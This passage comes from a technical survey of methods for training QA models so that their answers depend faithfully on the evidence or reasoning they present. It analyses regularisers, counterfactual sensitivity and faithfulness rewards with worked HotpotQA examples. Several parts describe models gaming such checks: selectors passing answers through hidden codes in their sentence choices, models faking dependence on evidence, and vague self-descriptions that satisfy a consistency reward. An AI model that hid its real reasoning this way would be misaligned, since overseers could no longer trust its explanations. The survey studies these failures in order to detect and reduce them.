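(The appendix labels the last value in each set $c_1$ a second time, which must be a misprint for $c_3$.)

In the joint model, the most expensive combination is a right answer with the wrong explanation. Suppose the model gives the gold answer a probability of 0.9 but the gold facts only 0.2. Then

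$$J = 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 4.96 + 0.1 \times (0.2 \times 2.02 + 0.8 \times 3.10) \approx 3.86$$

If the probability of the gold facts rises to 0.9, $J$ falls to about 0.66. The size of this fall depends on the probability the model gives the gold answer. If the gold answer had a probability of only 0.1, the same rise in the probability of the gold facts would lower $J$ from 2.99 to 1.96, about a third as much. The usual loss would fall by the same amount whatever the model answered.

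### Which way the term pushes

Multiplying out the brackets shows where the coupling comes from:

$$J = c_3 - (c_3 - c_1)\, p_a - (c_3 - c_2)\, p_e - (c_1 + c_2 - c_3)\, p_a\, p_e$$

Only the last part contains both probabilities. If $c_3$ equaled $c_1 + c_2$, that part would be zero, and $J$ would reward the gold answer and the gold facts separately, as the usual loss does. So how strongly $J$ ties the answer to the facts depends on $c_1 + c_2 - c_3$, which is 3.88 for the joint model.

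The partial derivatives give the rate at which $J$ changes when one probability rises and the other stays fixed. For the gold facts,

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p_e} = -c_1\, p_a - (c_3 - c_2)(1 - p_a) = -1.08 - 3.88\, p_a$$

This is negative for every value of $p_a$, so giving more probability to the gold facts always lowers $J$, even when the answer is wrong. The effect is more than four times as strong when the model is certain of the gold answer (4.96) as when it gives that answer zero probability (1.08).

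For the gold answer,

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p_a} = (c_1 - c_3)(1 - p_e) - c_2\, p_e = 1.86 - 3.88\, p_e$$

Raising the probability of the gold answer lowers $J$ only when $p_e$ exceeds 1.86/3.88, or about 0.48. Below that point it raises $J$, because the loss is higher for a right answer with the wrong explanation than for getting both wrong.

It may seem perverse to penalise a right answer, but there is some sense in it, because a model that finds the answer without the facts has probably taken a shortcut. The usual loss also limits the effect. Its terms for the first and last word of the answer add up to $-\log p_a$, which falls at a rate of $1/p_a$, so the slope of the two together is

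$$-\frac{1}{p_a} + 1.86 - 3.88\, p_e$$

This can be positive only when $p_e$ is below about 0.22. If the gold facts had zero probability, the combined loss would be lowest with the gold answer at about 0.54. So training limits the model's confidence in a right answer only when the model has missed the gold facts almost completely. Lowering that confidence reduces the loss without improving the explanation.

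With the constants for Select and Forget, the derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p_e} = -1.37 + 0.19\, p_a \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p_a} = -0.43 + 0.19\, p_e$$

Both are negative for all probabilities between 0 and 1, so $J$ always rewards the gold answer and the gold facts. It barely ties the two together, because $c_1 + c_2 - c_3$ is $-0.19$, which is close to zero and has the opposite sign from the joint model's value. The reward for the gold answer gets slightly smaller as the model finds the gold facts. In Select and Forget, the mask already supplies most of the coupling, so the regulariser may have had little left to add. Any benefit it brings there comes mostly from additional training on the gold labels.

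### A sum in place of a product

Schuff and colleagues first define $p_e$ as the product of the probabilities of all the gold facts, which is the probability of selecting every one of them if the selections are independent. In their experiments, they replaced the product with a sum, so $p_e$ was no longer a probability. They describe the sum as numerically more stable and report that it gave slightly better results on the development set.

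Replacing the product with a sum changes the term considerably. In the invented Ghanzi example, the model gave a probability of 0.9 to the sentence that places Ghanzi in the Kalahari and 0.1 to the sentence with the Kalahari's area. The product is 0.09, correctly reflecting that the model is unlikely to list both. The sum is 1.0, which the product would reach only if the model were certain of both facts. With the gold answer at 0.9, $J$ is 4.36 with the product and 0.20 with the sum. The sum therefore nearly removes the penalty when the answer is right but its source is missing from the explanation, which is the case that motivated the regulariser.

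The direction of training also changes. With the product, the push on each fact is proportional to the probability of the other, so the missing sentence about the Kalahari's area gets nine times the push of the sentence already selected, whereas the sum pushes both equally.

A sum can also exceed 1. Nishida and colleagues counted between two and eight gold facts per development question in HotpotQA, with more than two in about a third of the questions. If the model gives two gold facts a probability of 0.9 each, $p_e$ is 1.8 and $1 - p_e$ is negative, so $J$ becomes a reward of about 3.46 instead of a penalty. With the Select and Forget constants, the derivative for the gold answer turns positive once the sum passes about 2.26. On a question with three gold facts that all get high probabilities, $J$ would then slightly discourage the right answer.

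Dividing the sum by the number of gold facts would prevent this, since $p_e$ would then be an average between 0 and 1. Schuff and colleagues do not mention doing this. Even with an average, $J$ in the Ghanzi example would be 2.49, well below the 4.36 that the product gives.

With a plain sum, $J$ also begins to reward the gold answer much earlier. One gold fact with a probability of 0.5 is enough to pass the 0.48 threshold, even if the model ignores all the others. The penalty on right answers with poor explanations, the most distinctive feature of the joint model's constants, therefore probably applies to few questions.

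### What the term does not measure

Whichever definition of $p_e$ one uses, $J$ compares the model's answer with the gold answer and its facts with the gold facts. It does not check whether the model's answer is in the facts the model presents. That check usually agrees with $J$ when the model gets both the answer and the facts right, but the two can disagree when the answer is wrong.

Suppose the model answers the Ghanzi question with the area of Ghanzi, which is 117,910 square kilometres in the sentence Schuff reproduces, and gives the correct figure for the Kalahari a probability of 0.1. If the model lists the sentence about Ghanzi's area as its explanation and gives the gold facts a joint probability of 0.1, $J$ is 3.14. If it lists the two Kalahari sentences instead, with a joint probability of 0.9, $J$ is 1.96. $J$ is therefore higher for the explanation that would reveal the source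 of the mistake than for the one that conceals it.

The usual loss has the same fault, which in $J$ comes from making $c_2$ smaller than $c_3$. If $c_2$ were larger than $c_3$, listing the gold facts would give a higher loss whenever the gold answer had a low enough probability, and training would push the model to list something else. But any other sentence would avoid that higher loss, including one about a different desert, because $J$ does not distinguish between the sentence the model used and a random one.

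$J$ also does not depend on extra facts. Only gold facts enter into $p_e$, so changing the probability of the irrelevant sentence about Ghanzi's size from 0 to 1 would not change $J$. A model that listed every sentence in the ten paragraphs would get the best possible $p_e$. The ordinary cross-entropy still penalises each wrong sentence, but adding $J$ shifts the balance towards longer explanations. The regularised joint model lists more of the gold facts, but with lower precision. Adding $J$ can therefore remove a silent fact while increasing the number of unused facts.

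*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) describes a related family of methods for text classifiers that looks more directly at what a model used. The loss is

$$L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{expl}}$$

where $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual cross-entropy on the label. To calculate $L_{\text{expl}}$, an attribution technique first estimates how relevant each input word was to the classifier's output. The loss then grows with the distance between these estimates and the words that people marked as the justification. In $J$, by contrast, the facts come from a separate output that may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. But this approach relies on the attribution technique being accurate, and it still pulls the model towards a human explanation, whether or not the model's answer is the one that explanation supports.

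### How Schuff and colleagues chose the constants

The constant $c_2$ is smaller than $c_3$ in both models, probably because of the tuning rather than because Schuff and colleagues wanted gold explanations for wrong answers. They ran 100 random trials, drawing each constant uniformly between 0 and 5 and choosing the product or the sum with equal probability. They kept the model with the largest percentage of answers inside the selected facts, because they wanted good coupling without directly optimising the answer-location score, LocA, which they would later report. However, LocA is based mainly on that percentage, so the two are far from independent.

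The criterion measures whether the model's own answer lies in its own facts, which $J$ does not measure. It therefore ties the answer to the facts to some extent, but only by choosing among finished models, so it does not inform any individual training step.

The criterion shares $J$'s other weakness, since it ignores extra facts. A model that selected every sentence would have all its answers inside the explanation, except those that come from article titles, which never count as facts. Among 100 trials, the criterion will therefore tend to favour constants that make the model list more sentences. A $c_3$ well above $c_2$ does that, because it rewards gold facts even when the answer is wrong.

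The exact values deserve little weight. The joint model's $c_1$ of 4.96 is almost at the top of the range, so a larger value might have done even better. A hundred trials are also few for tuning three constants, and the differences between good trials may be partly due to chance. Anyone using the regulariser on another dataset would have to tune it again, preferably with a criterion that penalises unnecessary facts.

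### A literal penalty on answers outside the facts

A loss term can check directly whether the answer lies in the facts. As an illustration, and not a term from Schuff and colleagues, take every span $a$ that the model could give as its answer, with probability $P(a)$. Let $i(a)$ be the sentence that contains the span and $p_{i(a)}$ the probability that the model lists that sentence as a fact. The penalty is

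$$L_{\text{out}} = \sum_{a} P(a)\left(1 - p_{i(a)}\right)$$

The penalty is the probability that the answer would fall outside the explanation if the model drew its answer and its facts at random from its own predictions. It uses no gold labels, so it works the same way for right and wrong answers.

In the Ghanzi example, suppose the model gives 900,000 square kilometres, the Kalahari's area, a probability of 0.9 and the figure for Ghanzi 0.1. The sentence with the Kalahari's area has a probability of 0.1 of appearing in the explanation, and the sentence with the Ghanzi figure has a probability of 0.8. The penalty is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. Raising the probability of the Kalahari sentence to 0.9 reduces the penalty to 0.11.

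The model could also reduce the penalty by changing its answer. If it moved 0.9 of the probability to the figure for Ghanzi and left its facts as they were, the penalty would be 0.27. The answer would then match the explanation but be wrong. The usual answer loss discourages this, so the penalty's weight must be large enough to affect training but small enough not to override the answer labels.

The weight matters even more for wrong answers. When the model takes its answer from the sentence about Ghanzi's size, $L_{\text{out}}$ pushes that sentence into the explanation, where it belongs. But the sentence isn't gold, so the usual cross-entropy pushes it out. As the sentence's probability $p$ rises, its cross-entropy rises at a rate of $1/(1-p)$, which is at least 1. The penalty falls at a rate equal to the total probability of the answers in that sentence, which is at most 1. With a weight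 of 1, the penalty could therefore never outweigh the cross-entropy. With a weight of 5 and answers in the sentence totalling 0.9, the two would balance at a $p$ of about 0.78, and the model would list the sentence at the usual thresholds.

Like this penalty, the hinge penalty in the later pipeline of Nishida and colleagues links facts to the location of an answer, but it uses the gold answer instead of the one the model gives. Their earlier experiment enforced the rule absolutely by blocking all answers outside the predicted facts. A penalty during training would at least let the selector adapt.

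The literal penalty would have its own limitations. It is zero if the model lists every sentence, so it needs a second penalty on length, like the one Lei and colleagues used for beer reviews. It does not apply to yes-or-no questions, whose answers have no location in the text. It also does not detect an unlisted fact that led the model to the answer without containing it. To penalise that kind of dependence, training has to compare the model's behaviour with and without the evidence. *Robustifying Multi-hop QA through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training* (2021) does this by discouraging confident answers when the evidence is missing from the passage.

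## Penalties and rewards that compare answers with and without the evidence

If a model bases its answer on a sentence, deleting that sentence should change the answer or at least lower the model's confidence in it. Training can check for this by running the model twice, once on the full evidence and once on a damaged version, and comparing the results. Schuff and colleagues' 2020 regulariser uses only one run, so it cannot make this comparison. Two runs take more computation, but most of the difficulty is in deciding how to damage the evidence.

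### Passages with the evidence taken out

In *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021) set out to train a model to be confident when a passage contains both the answer and the reasons for it, and unsure when the reasons are missing. In one example, the question is which country got independence when World War II ended. Given only a sentence saying that Korea got independence in 1945, models answer Korea, apparently because the question asks for a country. The answer is right, but the passage doesn't include the date the war ended.

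They call a passage evidence-negative if it contains the answer without all of the evidence. They made such passages from HotpotQA in three ways: by keeping only the sentence with the answer, by adding irrelevant paragraphs to that sentence, and by pairing one gold paragraph with a distractor. This requires labels for the two gold paragraphs but no annotated facts. Some of the passages must be mislabelled, since a few HotpotQA questions need only one paragraph. For those questions, training may teach the model to assign low confidence to an answer that the text fully supports.

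Evidence-positive passages should contain the answer and all the evidence. They are harder to make without annotated facts, so Lee and colleagues had the partly trained model search for them.

1. The search starts with a set $E$ that contains only the sentence with the answer.
2. It tries every other sentence $s$ in the passage $C$ and measures how much inserting $s$ into $E$ raises the probability of the gold answer $A$. It also measures how much that probability falls when $s$ and $E$ disappear from the full passage.
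3. It adds the sentence with the highest total to $E$ and repeats step 2. It stops when the best total is negative, or after five rounds.

The total for a sentence is

$$\left[P(A \mid q, E \cup \{s\}) - P(A \mid q, E)\right] + \left[P(A \mid q, C) - P(A \mid q, C \setminus (E \cup \{s\}))\right]$$

Suppose the model gives the answer 900,000 square kilometres a probability of 0.6 when it reads only the sentence with the Kalahari's area. Adding the sentence that places Ghanzi in the Kalahari raises this to 0.9, and adding the sentence about Ghanzi's size instead lowers it to 0.5. The first bracket is then 0.3 for the useful sentence and −0.1 for the useless one.

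(The second bracket is odd as printed. $E$ always includes the answer sentence, so the deletion removes the answer from the passage unless another sentence repeats it, and the bracket can then hardly tell one candidate from another. It evidently did more than that in practice. Measured against the gold facts, the search reached an F1 of 69.35 with both brackets and 54.05 with insertion alone.)

On the training set, the search found about 87% of the gold facts, and about 61% of the sentences it picked were gold. Lee and colleagues trained the model for three rounds through the training data before running the search, because an untrained model's probabilities would be a poor guide. They then trained it for three more rounds with the new passages included.

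### Lowering confidence in the right place

The obvious way to make a model unsure on evidence-negative passages is to penalise it for being far from uniform, that is, from giving every possible answer the same probability. The usual measure of distance between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{p'(a)}$$

For example, a question might have two possible answers, to which $p$ gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If $p'$ gives the same probabilities, the divergence is 0. If $p'$ gives both answers 0.5, it is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37. If $p'$ reverses the two probabilities, it is about 1.76. The divergence grows without limit as the probability that $p'$ gives the first answer approaches 0.

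A uniform penalty would therefore be 0.37 when the model is 90% confident without the evidence. Lee and colleagues expected that training the model to be less confident in the sentence with the answer on its own could also make it less confident in that sentence when the evidence is there, because the same network reads both kinds of passage and the sentence appears in both.

Their alternative adds a second output layer to the same encoder and deliberately trains it to be bad. This layer learns to give the gold answer from evidence-negative passages, which it can usually do only by taking shortcuts. The main layer then gets credit for differing from it on those passages. With $\hat P$ for the biased layer's probabilities and $P$ for the main layer's, the added loss is

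$$-\log \hat P(A) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\hat P \,\|\, P)$$

The first term trains the biased layer. The second holds $\hat P$ fixed, so it updates the main layer instead. On evidence-positive passages, the main layer trains on the gold answer as usual.

This term rewards the main layer more for being confidently wrong than for being undecided. If the biased layer gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the main layer gets a credit of 0.37 for being undecided and 1.76 for being confident in the wrong answer. The weight $\lambda$ was only 0.01, which probably kept this from doing much harm.

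Lee and colleagues measured the models' confidence when given either the gold facts or the answer sentence alone. The uniform penalty lowered confidence on the answer sentence alone and left it about the same on the gold facts, so the feared side effect did not clearly appear. The biased layer did better, lowering confidence on the answer sentence alone and raising it on the gold facts.

The table gives answer F1 on the HotpotQA development set. The baseline is a model trained on single paragraphs. The challenge set is the 1,653 of 7,405 questions on which that baseline scores zero when it reads one paragraph at a time.

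| Model | What it reads | All questions | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One paragraph | 68.65 | 0 |
| Baseline | Two paragraphs | 62.01 | 30.07 |
| Lee and colleagues | One paragraph | 32.61 | 19.81 |
| Lee and colleagues | Two paragraphs | 68.08 | 41.69 |
| Lee and colleagues | Selected sentences | 70.21 | 44.57 |
| The same, with the uniform penalty | Selected sentences | 69.64 | 42.54 |
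| The same, no evidence-positive passages | Selected sentences | 68.51 | 40.78 |
| The same, neither kind of passage | Selected sentences | 66.42 | 40.75 |

The new model's score drops from 68.08 to 32.61 when it gets one paragraph instead of two. This is the most encouraging result, because a model that depends on its evidence should do badly without it. The comparison with the baseline exaggerates the effect, though, because the baseline was trained on single paragraphs and the new model was not.

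The last rows give less support for training on missing evidence. Adding only the evidence-negative passages improved F1 by 2.1 points on all questions but by only 0.03 on the challenge set, where shortcuts should help least. Nearly all of the gain on the challenge set came after the evidence-positive passages were added too. Lee and colleagues did not test the evidence-positive passages alone, so the gain may depend on using both kinds.

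The best version also borrows from the first view, because its answering model reads only five selected sentences. A separate selector, trained on the sentences that the search found, picks them. The search looks for evidence that supports the gold answer, so when the model gives a wrong answer, this training doesn't tie that answer to any evidence. The 2020 regulariser has the same weakness.

### Corrupting the explanation itself

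Another approach is to damage the explanation, rather than the passage, and see whether the answer changes. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, use a method called Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization (CSR) to do this with language models that write out a reasoning trace before they answer. On HotpotQA, the trace is a sequence of supporting sentences, so it plays the same part as the facts that Schuff and colleagues' models list. Each CSR training step goes as follows.

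1. The model reads the question $X$ and produces a trace $T$ and an answer.
2. A small second network, the editor, corrupts the trace. For HotpotQA it may swap the entity that links the two articles, negate a relation or slip in a plausible distractor sentence.
3. A verifier checks that the original trace was sound and the edited one, $T'$, is not. If either check fails, the model trains on the ordinary loss alone.
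4. The model reads $T'$ and produces a new set of probabilities for the answer $Y$.

The loss is

$$L_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p(Y \mid T, X) \,\|\, p(Y \mid T', X)\right)$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0.5. Because of the minus sign, training makes the divergence larger. A model that was 90% sure of its answer gets no credit if the corruption leaves it just as sure. In the example with two answers, it gets 0.37 before weighting if it becomes undecided and 1.76 if it reverses its probabilities.

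The editor is also trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for edits that the verifier rejects and that change the answer a lot, and a lower reward for long edits. Sensitivity is the share of correctly answered questions for which a corrupted trace changes the answer. On HotpotQA, it was 59.8% with random swaps and 84.6% with the trained editor. Akter and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-2-13B, a 2023 language model, and compared CSR with ordinary fine-tuning and with a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of the reasoning. All figures are percentages.

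| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, CSR | Sensitivity, ordinary | Sensitivity, process reward | Sensitivity, CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 22.4 | 52.3 | 85.1 |
| HotpotQA | 78.1 | 77.2 | 25.1 | 49.8 | 84.6 |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 76.8 | 76.1 | 19.8 | 47.9 | 82.3 |
| PubMedQA (biomedicine) | 70.8 | 70.1 | 28.7 | 41.4 | 67.3 |
| Natural Questions, with search | 42.1 | 41.7 | 18.3 | not given | 34.9 |

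Accuracy falls by less than a point everywhere, and sensitivity rises a great deal everywhere except on Natural Questions. The Natural Questions setting is the closest to how people use such systems today, because the model answers from retrieved passages and cites them. The exact figures deserve some caution, because Akter and colleagues give the sensitivity for the same version of CSR on HotpotQA as 84.6% in one place and 80.5% in another.

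### Following the trace or reacting to the damage

Sensitivity is also almost exactly what CSR trains for, so a high score may be easy to get. A model could learn to spot a corrupted trace and give a different answer without working out what the trace implies.

Akter and colleagues tested the simplest version of this, in which the model memorises its reaction to particular edits, by training on one type of edit and testing on another. A model trained on HotpotQA with swapped entities changed 76.8% of its answers when the test swapped words like "before" and "after", compared with 15.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. A model trained on edits to arithmetic signs changed 64.2% of its answers when the test swapped "all" and "some", compared with 8.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. The models had therefore not just memorised how to react to the edits they were trained on.

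CSR models don't react to every change either. On HotpotQA, the CSR model kept its answer under 94.3% of paraphrases, compared with 78.2% for the ordinary model. But a model that had learned to detect broken reasoning well would pass both tests, because the held-out edits still break the trace and the paraphrases don't.

The answer a model gives after its trace is edited would settle whether it reasons from the trace or only detects the edit. If an edited trace consistently places Ghanzi in the Namib and gives the Namib's area, a model that reasons from the trace should answer with that area, while a model that only detects the edit could give any answer. The KL term does not favor the implied answer, and the sensitivity score counts any change. Akter and colleagues do not report how often the new answer is the one the edited trace supports.

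Akter and colleagues give one example. Jessie has 20 dollars and spends 8 on crayons, and the original trace ends with 20 − 8 = 12 dollars left. The edit changes this to 20 + 8 = 12. The ordinary model still answers 12, and the CSR model answers 28. They conclude that the ordinary model ignored its trace, but it may well have followed the trace by copying the 12, which the edit left in place. The CSR model redid the sum, which is better evidence of reasoning from the trace, though it is only one case.

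It is also debatable whether a model should follow a corrupted trace at all. If the paragraphs are still in view and say that Ghanzi is in the Kalahari, a careful reader would notice the mistake in the trace and answer 900,000 square kilometres anyway. CSR penalises the model for doing this. As with Select and Forget, the penalty makes it easier for a user to catch the mistake, but the model may lose some ability to correct its own slips. Measuring sensitivity alone does not distinguish this loss from an improvement.

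### Rewarding explanations that report what changed the decision

Lee's and Akter's methods change how the model answers. Training could instead teach the model to report in its explanation what the answer depended on. Reinforcement learning suits this because it needs only a score for each finished output. The model writes several explanations, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

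Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, insert a word or a hint into a question and check whether the model's decision changes. In one example, Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model must say whether Jordan did this to be helpful or to take credit. If adding the word "secretly" switches the answer to taking credit, the word influenced the decision, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions an insertion that influenced the decision or omits one that didn't. It is 0 if the explanation omits an insertion that had influence, which corresponds to a silent fact, or mentions one that had none, which corresponds to an unused fact.

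The data are balanced so that half of the insertions are influential. A model that always or never mentions the insertion gets an average reward of 0.5 and shows no correlation between influence and mention. For Llama-3.1-8B, training raised this correlation from near zero to 0.536 for random words and 0.664 for hints about what the user believes. If the model mentions half of the insertions, a correlation of 0.664 means that influence and mention agree about 83% of the time. The skill was fairly narrow, since a model trained on random words reached a correlation of only 0.178 on hints.

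This couples the explanation to the decision in one direction only. The model has already made its decision and can see it when writing the explanation, so the explanation can report what mattered but cannot restrict the decision. Cheah and colleagues also computed influence only once, before training. As training changes the model, a word that used to switch its answer may no longer do so. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from decisions drifting towards the old labels.

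Old labels may be less of a problem than they seem. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions such as "if the hint were removed, how would your answer change?", with labels $e$ taken from the original model $M_0$. Their loss has two parts:

$$-\log p_M(e \mid q) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p_{M_0}(y \mid x) \,\|\, p_M(y \mid x)\right)$$

The first teaches the explanations. The second keeps the trained model $M$'s ordinary answers $y$ close to those of the original. (The sign is the opposite of the one in CSR, so here training makes the divergence small.)

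The trained model's answers still drifted somewhat from the original model's. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation fitted its new behaviour in 79% of cases for multiple-choice questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals, even though every label described the old behaviour. Without the KL term, explanations fitted the original model better than the trained one.

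Guo and colleagues also copied activations (the numbers a network computes along the way) from the network's run on one prompt into its run on another, and measured how far each copy shifted the answer and the explanation. The correlation between the two shifts was 0.89 when the model was trained with the KL term and 0.527 without it. This suggests that the explanation comes to rely on the same internal computation as the answer, which is stronger evidence of faithfulness than matching outputs.

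Their account of when this happens is less settled. In one experiment, explanations tracked current behaviour when at least 70% of the labels agreed with it, but not when only 60% did. Yet labels from a Llama model, which agreed with Qwen's own on 53% of examples, also worked, although accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Guo and colleagues made the disagreeing labels in the first experiment at random, and random errors are probably more harmful than another model's systematic ones.

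Self-CTRL (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model when its general description of its own behaviour matches what it does. The description and the behaviour are sampled separately, so the model can't see one while writing the other, and a judge or a formula scores how well the description predicts the behaviour. Training can then update the description, the behaviour or both.

In one experiment, the model learned to imitate flips of 100 biased coins and had to state each coin's bias. After consistency training, its stated biases matched the flips more closely, with $R^2$ rising from 0.24 to 0.64 on coins held out from that training. In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct described when it refuses requests, and Gemini wrote new requests that Llama would refuse according to that description. Llama refused 36% of them before its descriptions were trained and 92% afterwards. Updating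 Llama's behaviour instead of its descriptions cut the success rate of attacks on a safety benchmark from 15.0% to 0.5%.

A model can satisfy a consistency reward by describing its behaviour vaguely. Pres and colleagues found that models often ended up saying they follow the principle "be safe", which fits almost anything they do. They prevented this with structured prompts, extra reward terms and a jury of judges with conflicting ethical views, who tend to disagree about vague rules. The reward still covers only behaviour that comes up in training. When they applied the method to Qwen3-8B, the model seldom refused, so there were too few refusals to test its descriptions against.

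### Adding an evidence score to an answer score

Many systems that answer from retrieved documents train on a simpler reward that adds a score for the evidence to a score for the answer. *GRACE* and *EvidenceRL* are recent examples, though they differ in an important detail.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, train a model to begin its output with either a block of quoted evidence or a warning that the evidence is insufficient, and then to answer. In half of the training examples, they withhold the supporting passages and put distractors in their place. The reward builds up in stages:

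- An output in the wrong format gets 0, and one in the right format gets 0.5.
- Choosing correctly between evidence and warning adds 1. After a wrong choice, the reward stops at 0.5.
- After a correct choice of evidence, the model also gets $\alpha s_E + \beta s_A$, where $s_E$ and $s_A$ measure how much the quoted evidence and the answer overlap with the gold versions.

The second stage does compare cases with and without evidence. When the passages are missing, the model earns nothing extra for a right answer it remembers from earlier training, much as in Nishida and colleagues' pipeline with its "Can Not Answer" label. On 500 HotpotQA questions, a trained Qwen3-4B responded correctly to 81.2%, counting proper warnings as correct, compared with 77.8% for the same model with prompting alone. It warned correctly on 66.2% of the questions without sufficient evidence, up from 60.8%.

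Once the model has chosen the evidence block, though, the rest of the reward is a sum. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, a response to the Ghanzi question that gives the right area but an irrelevant quotation earns 0.5 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2.5. A response that quotes the two Kalahari sentences but gives an answer sharing no words with the right one also earns 2.5. Improving the quotation adds the same amount whether or not the answer is right, and whether or not the model used the quotation to reach it.

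Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, use a sum without such a gate:

$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{correct}} + 2\, r_{\text{grounding}}$$

For the last term, a separate model estimates whether the source text entails or contradicts the system's written reasoning, on a scale from 0 for clear contradiction to 1 for clear support. A right answer whose reasoning contradicts the source can therefore score 2, while a wrong answer with well-supported reasoning can score 3.

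On heart diagnoses, this training raised the F1 of Llama-3.2-3B's top three diagnoses from 37.0 to 54.5, and the share of predictions that were both correct and supported from 31.8% to 61.6%. On bar exam questions, it raised the share of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers whose reasoning the evidence entails from 32.8% to 67.6%. Tamo and colleagues call this faithfulness. It is a useful property, but it isn't faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because a model that first recalls the answer and then writes reasoning to fit the source would score just as well. No part of the reward tests for this by removing the evidence.

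So a sum of this kind does not itself couple the answer to the evidence. Like the 2020 regulariser when $c_3$ equals $c_1 + c_2$, it has no part that depends on both at once. Cheah's reward does contain such a part. With $I$ for influence and $M$ for mention, each 0 or 1, it equals

$$1 - I - M + 2IM$$

and the last term makes a mention valuable only when the word mattered. Some coupling may still develop under a sum, because reading the evidence is often the easiest way to get the answer right, and a model that has just quoted a sentence can make use of it. But the reward would be equally high if it didn't.

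A reward could link the two by multiplying them instead of adding them. For example, it could be the answer score times the drop in the answer's probability when the quoted sentences are deleted. If the answer score is 1 and deleting the two Kalahari sentences lowers the probability of 900,000 square kilometres from 0.9 to 0.1, the reward is 0.8. If the model instead quotes the sentence about the town's size, deleting it does not change the probability, so the reward is 0.

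However, a current model may already have learned the area of the Kalahari in training. Deleting the sentences would then barely lower its confidence, so it would get almost no reward for a right answer with the right evidence. It could get more by learning to answer as if it hadn't learned the area whenever the sentences are missing, and nobody could distinguish this from real dependence on the text by looking only at its answers.

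## Third view: a selected explanation may still not determine the answer

Sceptics object to both remedies because an answer can depend on the selected sentences without depending on what they mean. The selector reads the whole text, so it can work out the answer and signal it to the answerer through its choice of sentences. Even when the selector finds the right facts, the answerer may use only one of them.

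### A selector that passes on the answer

Take a yes-or-no question: is the desert around Ghanzi larger than the Namib? A proper explanation would place Ghanzi in the Kalahari and give the areas of both deserts. In this invented example, the ten paragraphs also contain two sentences that have no bearing on the question, "Maun is a town in Botswana" and "Windhoek, the capital of Namibia, lies to the west". A selector and an answerer that train together could arrive at this routine:

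1. The selector reads all ten paragraphs and works out that the answer is yes.
2. It selects a sentence with a comma for yes and a sentence without one for no. Here it selects the sentence about Windhoek.
3. The answerer receives that sentence, detects the comma and answers yes.

The routine works for other questions too, since almost any ten paragraphs contain sentences of both kinds. If $h(q, C)$ is the answer that the selector works out, and $e_{\text{yes}}$ and $e_{\text{no}}$ are the two sentences, then

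$$a = g(q, E) = g\left(q,\, e_{h(q, C)}\right) = h(q, C)$$

A model that reads everything produced the answer, so the answer is as good as that model's. Yet the routine meets the formal condition for an explanation that determines the answer. The answerer uses only $q$ and $E$, so rewriting the other sentences while holding the selection fixed would not change the answer. The condition is too weak because it doesn't require that a reader can see why the answer follows from $E$.

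Training with a loss that counts only answers can favour the code. Suppose the selector's hidden answer, and therefore the code, is right for 90% of questions. An honest selector might find all the facts for 80% of questions, with an answerer that is right 95% of the time when it has them and half the time when it doesn't. Overall accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 86%, which is lower than with the code.

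Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, call this degeneration. Their toy example is a selector that keeps only the first word of a text for one label and only the last word for the other. They argue that degeneration can occur whenever a selector and answerer train together and the selector can guess the label well.

A code can consist of words that a reader would find a sensible explanation. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that starts with an ordinary classifier, which reads a whole review and decides whether it is positive. A selector then passes on the three most positive words if the classifier judged the review positive, and the three most negative words otherwise. The decision still came from the classifier, which remains as opaque as before.

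In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a related failure that needs no code. In their invented example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector classifies the review as negative because it has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. It then passes the word "disappointed" to the answerer, which also classifies the review as negative. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would flip the answer, though neither word appears in the explanation.

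This second failure is more relevant to HotpotQA, because most of its answers are spans, which a comma can't supply. A selector can, however, leave the answerer only one option. If the selector passes on just the sentence with the Kalahari's area, the answerer will return 900,000 square kilometres because its input contains no other area. The selector has connected Ghanzi to the Kalahari, but the explanation omits that connection.

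### Evidence from trained models

Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether the positions of the words a trained selector picks can reveal the answer. They gave a separate network only those positions and had it predict the original model's decision. For the method of Lei and colleagues, the network predicted correctly for 69.1% of long film reviews and 59.7% of short review sentences, where guessing would give 50%. For FRESH, which trains its parts one after another, the figures were 54.2% and 52.2%.

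They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the answerer uses the pattern. Part of the pattern may not be a code, since the positions also show how long a review is and where its opinions appear, and both could differ between positive and negative reviews. Still, the lower figures for FRESH are consistent with the idea that joint training encourages codes.

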